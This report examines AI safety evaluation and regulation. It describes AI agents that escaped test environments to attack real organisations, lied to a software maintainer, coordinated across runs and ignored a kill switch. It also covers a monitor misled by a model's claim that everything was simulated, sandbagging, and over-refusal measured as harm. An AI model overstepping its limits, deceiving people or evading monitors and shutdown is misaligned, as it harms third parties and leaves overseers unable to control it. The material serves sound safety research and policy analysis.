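### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

The simplest safety test sends a model one dangerous request and records whether it refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) aims more broadly to measure a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Refusals can also cause harm. A model that turns away everyone who mentions suicide gets a perfect refusal score but leaves people in crisis without support, which the paper counts as a failure, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

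Anthropic therefore recommends counting needless refusals as well as harmful help. In *RefusalBench*, a test built on biological research questions, nine of the models tested refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates for harmless requests range from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6). The benchmark's main score subtracts the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for dangerous ones. If both models refused exactly 95% of dangerous requests, Grok would score 0.92 and Kimi 0.04.

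Tests with a single message also miss harm that develops over a conversation. In an example from Anthropic's paper, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds harmless, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends testing such cases with a second model that plays the user and reacts to each answer, so the conversation can take a different course every time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

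If one bad reply fails a whole conversation, the failure rate depends on the conversation's length. A model with a 1% chance of a bad reply fails about 10% of ten-reply conversations, so testers can't fairly compare that rate with the rate for a model they tested in three-reply conversations. Testers also rely on AI judges to grade so many conversations. A judge may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even if it also contains the harmful information. Anthropic recommends checking judges against human experts.

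Cisco, a maker of network and security products, compared attacks made in a single prompt with attacks that continue over a longer conversation. It tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 longer conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in longer conversations. For the Claude models, it rose from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%.

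Part of such a rise comes from having more chances. If every message had an independent 18% chance of success, six or seven messages would reach 73%. That can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better over several messages than on single prompts, and its 8% was the lowest rate of all. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its 88% rate by more than 40 percentage points.

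### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers usually run cybersecurity tests without classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to find out what a model could do for an attacker. In a typical exercise, called "capture the flag", the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find hidden text. Like the UL 9540A battery test, the exercise measures how severe the harm could be without the protection, but not how often the protection fails.

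A tester also has to decide whether to assess the model or the product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes this choice for outside testers of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards can refuse a task or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. A tester who wants to know what Fable 5 can do should exclude those tasks, but customers will get answers from both models.

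When a test runs without classifiers, keeping people outside it safe depends much more on the test's isolation from the internet. That isolation is a protective function, and it failed more than once in 2026.

### When the test environment failed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had assumed that the environment was sealed, but its barrier had an unknown flaw. OpenAI had also assumed that the agents could not work together, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged messages and that some 700 had joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this coordination, just as testing one Waymo car could not have revealed the jam in San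 Francisco.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. It has since tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents try to disable the monitors, according to Business Standard. Meta and Google disclosed their own incidents in August and September.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and identifies six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. But an internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the environment. One model took data from a real company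 that shared a name with the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed.

The open internet connection was a latent fault. It made no difference as long as a model stayed with the fictional target, and the results looked normal. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have exposed the problem. Such a check would have been a proof test. The affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

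Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how likely a model is to attack a real company when the network is open. Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the isolation probably held in most of them. One would have to count only the runs with an open connection to measure that risk.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. In September, Anthropic reported that this wider search had found no further cases of similar severity, though it relied on a Claude model to recognise them.

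In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the third model, an internal research version that stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. Researchers later replayed the run from that moment many times, and the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays, so the original good outcome had been mostly luck.

Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes new practices for outside testers. By November, the company had paused many tests that give models internet access, according to Ryan.

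### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

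| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

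The counts do not allow a fair comparison of the seven models. The five at the bottom averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of showing no misbehavior in nine. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. This also makes nine in 43 an unreliable estimate of Mythos 5's failure rate.

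According to AISI, one reason for the behaviour was a mistake in the prompt, which in some runs led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. Another was that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary. But agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

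A general security alarm revealed the activity on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control of internet access, added monitoring during the tests and reassessed how it designs them. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

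### Breaking the environment on purpose

Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests had pointed to the incidents. The tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic says such exercises are now a standard part of its pre-release testing. In one scenario, set on a simulated internet, the model can capture the flag only by going outside the stated limits. In another, it gets an ordinary programming job that it cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off space it works in.

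| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, flag exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

This is the same approach as testing a heater with its thermostat disabled. Anthropic had to search enormous archives to find the seven runs that made up the real incidents, whereas the flag exercise produced dozens of harmful actions. The results also show that a model that behaves well in one broken environment may not do so in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the flag exercises.

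The percentages don't estimate how often bad behaviour occurs in service. An automated tester, itself an AI model, adapted each scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably give lower rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often its customers' systems combine an impossible task with unclear permission. Extreme-value forecasting doesn't supply that frequency either, and without it nobody can convert the 33% into an overall risk.

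A third scenario imitates parts of the attack on Hugging Face. All eight models scored 0% on it. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to take shortcuts, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore detect at least one kind of dangerous model, which makes it less likely that the eight models scored 0% only because the test was too easy to pass.

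Anthropic also checked which safeguards would have stopped the original incidents. The classifiers from Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. This is a common-cause failure, since the same false claim served as the model's justification for the attack and kept the monitor from flagging most of it.

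### Test results and the decision to release

A pre-release test can influence a choice between models only if it is precise enough to distinguish them. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers omitting the training a mistake, and says that including it would probably have made the model less prone to the behaviour in the most serious incident.

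On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that testing can stop a release. It is less clear that the same tests would have caught a type of failure nobody had seen before, because developers already knew from the summer's incidents what to look for.

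### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave differently. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports, citing Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, that models in some scenarios recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and that they may do so more consistently than researchers can detect. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to reduce the monitoring it faces.

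In Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and treated this as permission to attack systems that were real. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's software did. In the later flag exercise, models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people or companies as bots or actors.

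Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this assumption. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure will usually be right to guess that it is in one. The flag exercise was also a simulation, so a tester who sees a harmful action there can't be certain that the model would have done the same to a company it considered real.

Establishing what a model believes is just as hard. In July, Anthropic largely accepted Mythos 5's stated reason for its actions and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgment in September, after researchers had replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

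One way to give a model fewer clues that it is being tested is to build tests from real usage. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of its own employees' work with Claude and adds realistic infrastructure. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a similar effort to simulate how models behave when AI companies use them internally.

Anthropic's replays of the real incidents are an extreme version of this, since most of what the model reads is genuine. Opus 5 declined to continue in 100% of replays from the moment when Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, but in almost none from a similar moment in the research model's run. This fits a warning from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems. He says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult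 to make results meaningful beyond the specific settings of a test. Each replay also covered only one step, and the model had to continue from another model's actions instead of its own.

Another limitation of records of ordinary work is that they mostly show ordinary conditions, so tests copied from them are very realistic but rarely include malfunctions. To test a malfunction, a developer still has to break something in one of those records, such as a permission or a network setting.

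## What do AI laws require developers to show about malfunctions before release?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design certain AI systems to withstand faults, but it doesn't specify which faults to test or what counts as a pass. EU machinery law is stricter and sometimes requires an outside examiner. California lets AI developers choose their own tests but requires them to publish a summary of the results. The United Kingdom has no law on the safety of frontier models, though a parliamentary committee asked for one in November 2026.

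### Resilience to faults in the AI Act

The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, education and access to credit, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that looks up each applicant's debts in an outside database. An ordinary test measures how well the scores predict repayment while the database works. To test for malfunctions, the developer would cut the connection (an explicit fault) or make the database return another person's debts (a silent fault).

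Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and the tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. A provider could meet these requirements by testing only typical operation.

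*Article 15*, published in its official text on a European Commission web page, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. It specifically includes problems that arise from interaction with people or other systems, so a wrong record from the bank's database would count.

But "as resilient as possible" sets no minimum. A provider may add a backup or a fail-safe plan but does not have to. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and robustness for which the provider has tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The provider should therefore warn the bank about database failures, but if it has never tested the system during one, it may know little about the effects.

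Lawyers could disagree about whether the Act makes fault testing compulsory. Article 9 requires testing to also ensure compliance with the other high-risk requirements, which include Article 15. A provider can hardly show that its system copes with losing its database connection if it has never cut that connection, so on this reading the Act requires fault tests without using the term. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, tends to support this reading and lists reports of robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions" among the evidence a provider should have. A provider could answer that it reviewed the design on paper and found it as resilient as possible. For most stand-alone systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to accept or reject that answer before release.

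*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, proposes that requirements such as robustness should depend on how severe and uncertain the risk is. Providers would then have a reason to test some faults more thoroughly than others, but they would still have to choose which faults to test.

The effects of a malfunction also help determine whether the Act treats a system as high-risk. Under the 2026 amendments, AI in a product does not automatically count as high-risk if it only assists users or optimises performance and its failure or malfunction poses no risk to health or safety, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). To apply that test, a manufacturer has to know what its product does when the AI fails. If it has only observed the AI working normally, it may conclude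 too easily that the high-risk rules don't apply.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament said the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary technical standards and other support were in place.

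Those standards would turn Article 15's requirements into test procedures. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting the standard on accuracy and robustness when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. To be as useful as the appliance standard, it would have to specify which faults to introduce, when in a task to introduce them, and what counts as a pass. For the credit-scoring system, it might require the tester to return an empty record and check that the system does not treat it as "no debts".

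The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, explains that Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Developers now know when the rules start, but if the standards are late again, they will have to design their own fault tests and defend them.

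A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A credit-scoring system that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale without meeting Article 15. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), criticises the delay because potentially harmful systems can stay in use for longer without the full safeguards. That is true, but the August 2026 date would have imposed the duty to be resilient without any agreed way to test for it.

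### Attacks on the largest models, and reports after release

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The article has applied since August 2025 and is not affected by the postponement. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models from cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

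Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention testing a model under abnormal conditions, such as an impossible task or the wrong permissions. Conditions of this kind led models to attack real organisations in 2026. A developer could do extensive adversarial testing, such as jailbreaking attempts, without creating them. The broader duty to assess systemic risks may well cover such tests, especially now that the 2026 incidents have shown the need for them.

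After a high-risk system is released, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on how it performs in use. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties will probably matter little before December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

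The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights. If the bank's database mixes up two customers and an employee notices in time, Article 73 does not apply. A separate article requires a provider to inform the authorities when it learns that its system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but this covers the near miss only if the provider recognises it as a sign of such a risk.

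### Machines that must stay safe when the control system fails

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, addresses malfunctions more directly. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, its requirements cover hazards in expected use and in "foreseeable abnormal situations". Faults in a control system's hardware or logic, foreseeable operator mistakes and lost wireless connections must not lead to a hazardous situation. Protective devices must remain fully effective or stop the machine.

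Under the regulation, a robot arm that slows down when its camera detects a person must not continue at full speed if the camera's cable breaks. The regulation also requires control systems in general to prevent hazardous situations. This matters when the camera works but the trained model overlooks a kneeling worker, which is a functional insufficiency. For machines that learn or act with some autonomy, the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space and prevent any change to its settings, including during learning, that could create a hazard. If an objective cannot be met with current technology, the manufacturer must come as close to it as it can.

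Most manufacturers assess their own machines. Six categories always require a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to do such assessments, and two of the six concern machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the other is machinery with such systems built in. The manufacturer can choose between three routes:

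- The notified body examines a sample of the type, and the manufacturer then checks that its production matches.
- The notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system.
- The notified body examines each machine individually.

An ordinary light barrier that detects people is in a less strict category. Its manufacturer can assess it without a notified body if the barrier follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If the manufacturer replaces the barrier with a self-evolving camera system, a notified body must assess the new system. A manufacturer might argue, however, that a model is not "self-evolving" if its parameters were fixed before sale.

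The regulation explicitly requires manufacturers to test crop sprayers and the structures that protect drivers when a vehicle rolls over. Its section on control systems has no explicit testing requirement, so manufacturers, notified bodies and standards determine which fault tests to run. For ordinary control systems, the second part of ISO 13849 lists faults for engineers to consider in valves, switches and electronic components, but nobody could write as complete a list for a neural network. One requirement helps with latent faults by making proof tests possible long after the sale. Where applicable, users must be able to test a machine's safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment they need.

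The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. Cars and aircraft were already outside it and have their own approval rules. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission must write the AI Act's substantive requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. EDRi objects that machinery law was not designed to cover every risk from AI, such as those from software that monitors workers and sets their pace. This is a serious objection regarding workers' rights, but for physical malfunctions the Machinery Regulation is arguably the stronger law. It applies earlier, prohibits hazards from control faults and requires an outside body to assess some uses of machine learning.

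### Publish and report: the American approach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, the companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

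None of this requires a fault test, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The state could therefore hold a company to a promise in its framework to test every model in a misconfigured environment, though the company could also choose not to include that promise.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. Lawmakers can use that evidence to write better rules later. The argument is persuasive for dangers nobody yet knows how to measure, but weaker for ordinary tool failures, because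 researchers already inject timeouts, false success messages and out-of-date values into agents' tools at little cost. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to go beyond SB 53 with a stronger system of evaluation.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but the list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attacks by models in the summer of 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, so it is debatable whether the definition covers them.

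California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to Singer and colleagues. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

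At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

Anthropic is lobbying for a federal law that would allow the government to stop a release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, which relies on reporting by Politico, describes the procedure:

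1. An independent evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce periodically assesses the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided this does not affect its independence.
2. If the evaluator finds a danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, it tells the department within 72 hours. The danger has to come from a biological weapon, an AI-enabled cyberattack or a loss of control over a model.
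3. The department takes the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who decides whether to halt the release.

This is roughly the reverse of aircraft certification, in which a manufacturer has to convince the FAA that an airliner is safe before it can carry passengers. Here the government would have to convince a judge that a model is dangerous. Whether malfunctions are considered would depend on the evaluators. An evaluator who tests only a model's abilities in a working environment might find nothing to report about the risk of losing control of it.

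Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes another federal proposal, linked to the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu. The proposal would require companies to report technological incidents or faults to the government and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Faults that hurt nobody are likely to far outnumber deaths, so the government could learn much more from reports of such faults than from reports of deaths.

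### The British committee's ten gaps

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models only with their developers' consent. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a release that poses unacceptable risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar criticism in more detail. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of safety evidence before release, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute gets access to new models before release, or that anyone acts when its assessment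 differs from the company's.

Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the remedies. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could:

- require independent checks of developers' safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit a release
- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control

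Developers of high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their claims before release. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. Waymo's cars began to pass school buses after a software release in August 2025, which shows why changes matter. However, such a rule depends on someone recognising which changes are material.

The summary does not mention fault injection. An independent check could still consist of benign tests in an environment where everything works, so the new regulator would have to ask specifically for tests under malfunction. The committee does want developers to report near misses as well as incidents. A rule that required reports only after serious harm would not have covered the stuck valves that preceded the Three Mile Island accident.

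Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that, at one session, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic said their companies would act on convincing evidence from British agencies that a model was dangerous. They added that they don't always control a model that another company hosts. The committee heard that each company sets its own safety thresholds and judges whether its models meet them.

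A legal power to stop a model is of little use if the off switch doesn't work. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a "kill switch" in 2026 and got past several fail-safes before staff stopped it by hand. A shutdown mechanism is a protective function, so its owner needs to test it before an emergency. A May 2026 amendment to a British cybersecurity bill would have given ministers the power to shut down data centres that host dangerous AI, and made operators install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Such an exercise would work as a proof test, as long as operators actually switched something off. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that 11 MPs supported the amendment but the government had not endorsed it.

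The government normally has two months to answer a Commons committee, so its formal reply is due in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told another committee on 30 November that humans must be able to step in if AI goes wrong and that independent experts should oversee developers, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that he wants developers to report incidents. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on AI safeguards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. His proposals overlap with several of the first committee's, but neither account mentions a power to block a release.

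### What each law or proposal requires

| Law or proposal | Fault testing | General testing | Disclosure | Action once harm or danger appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Arguably implied, with no set procedure | Required before release | Tested accuracy and robustness, in the instructions for use | Incident reports, corrections |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Not mentioned | Required, including attacks on the model | Documentation for the AI Office | Incident reports |
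| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Safe result required, choice of tests left open | Specified for some equipment | Technical file for authorities | Corrections, withdrawal, recall |
| California's SB 53 and the similar New York and Illinois frameworks | Not required | Chosen by the developer | Main requirement | Incident reports |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not mentioned | Outside auditor | Not a central element | No legal force |
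| Anthropic's proposed federal bill | Left to evaluators | Periodic outside evaluation | Evaluator's report to the government | Court order to halt a release |
| UK, current position on frontier models | None | Voluntary, with the AI Security Institute | Voluntary | No power to stop a release |
| UK committee's proposal | Not specified | Independently checked safety evidence | Evidence for the regulator | Reports of incidents and near misses, suspension |

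## Can enforcement after harm replace stress testing before release?

Most of the AI laws described so far leave the choice of fault tests to developers and respond mainly after something has gone wrong. In principle, that could be enough, because a developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for faults without being told to, and it probably knows better than any ministry where to look. Economists have studied when the expectation of paying for accidents makes companies careful enough, and medical devices and cars provide some practical evidence.

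### When the threat of paying works

If a company always had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would run a safety test whenever the test prevented more harm than it cost, and no law would need to require the test. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability (the legal duty to compensate victims) or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

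Liability usually makes better use of what companies know and costs less to run than regulation. A heater manufacturer knows how its thermostats wear and what a better one would cost. Courts act only after somebody has been harmed, whereas inspectors have to examine safe products too. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster ten times larger than its assets costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly across many people, appears years later or has several possible causes. Somebody with asthma, for example, could hardly have proved which Volkswagen diesel had made it worse.

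*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) uses a formal model to compare liability after harm with regulation before it. Regulators lack perfect information, and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay in full, so neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount. Neither is always better, and using both is generally best.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from a different problem. Under negligence law, a company pays only if it was less careful than a court thinks it should have been. It can't be sure beforehand how much care the court will require, so it may take the wrong amount. A safety standard can correct that, and it should be less strict than it would have to be without liability, because the threat of a lawsuit already makes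 companies take some care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed one more assumption, which they describe as mild.

For heaters, this would mean a short list of compulsory tests, such as the short-circuited thermostat, with liability for everything else.

### A $5 million test

An invented example shows how much depends on the size of the harm and of the company. Suppose a $5 million test, repeated every year, cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The reduction is 9 in 10,000, so the test saves an average of 0.0009 times the cost of the accident each year:

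| Whose loss | Loss if the accident happens | Average yearly saving | Worth $5 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $20 billion | $18 million | Yes |
| A company with only $1 billion to lose | $1 billion | $0.9 million | No |
| A company that could pay $20 billion but has a one in four chance of having to | $5 billion on average | $4.5 million | No |
| Society, with a smaller accident | $2 billion | $1.8 million | No |

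If an accident would cost $20 billion, society gains $13 million a year from the test after paying for it. But a company with $1 billion to lose would skip the test, because it makes financial sense only to a company that expects to lose at least $5.6 billion in an accident. If the accident would cost only $2 billion, requiring the test by law wastes $3.2 million a year.

The calculation also assumes that the test works. If the test lowers the risk only to 9 in 10,000, perhaps because it leaves out the malfunction most likely to cause the accident, society's gain from preventing the $20 billion accident falls to $2 million a year and the test is again a waste. The company won't learn its mistake from experience, whether it skips a good test or runs a poor one. A company that skips a good test for ten years saves $50 million and has a 99% chance of seeing no accident.

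Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the company's loss and society's. An insurer covering the full $20 billion would have to charge at least $20 million a year without the test but only $2 million with it, so the company would pay for the test to get the lower premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about frontier AI, says that in practice the liability system works through insurance. But the insurer has to know how likely the failure is with and without the test, and for rare failures of new technology there may be no past claims to base an estimate on. Insurers have also sometimes helped customers argue their way out of liability. The article suggests that no-fault rules, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness, leave less room for this.

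### What medical device recalls can and cannot show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices according to their risk. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Most moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, need only 510(k) clearance. For this, the manufacturer shows, often with bench tests alone, that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, are usually exempt from both.

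Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, review, followed every device that took one of the first two routes between 2008 and 2017 until the end of 2019:

| Route | Devices | Recalled at least once | Recalled for the most serious kind of hazard | Estimated chance of a recall within nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | 310 | 27.1% | 5.2% | 32% |
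| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 13% |

The gap in recalls doesn't show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. A faulty pacemaker is more likely to kill its user than a faulty wheelchair. The FDA also requires more monitoring of high-risk devices after approval, so their faults are more likely to be found. The counting method widens the gap further, because a manufacturer can modify an approved device dozens of times and any recall still counts against the original. Many earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion, partly because they looked only at recalled devices. About 97% of those had 510(k) clearance, but so did 99% of all devices.

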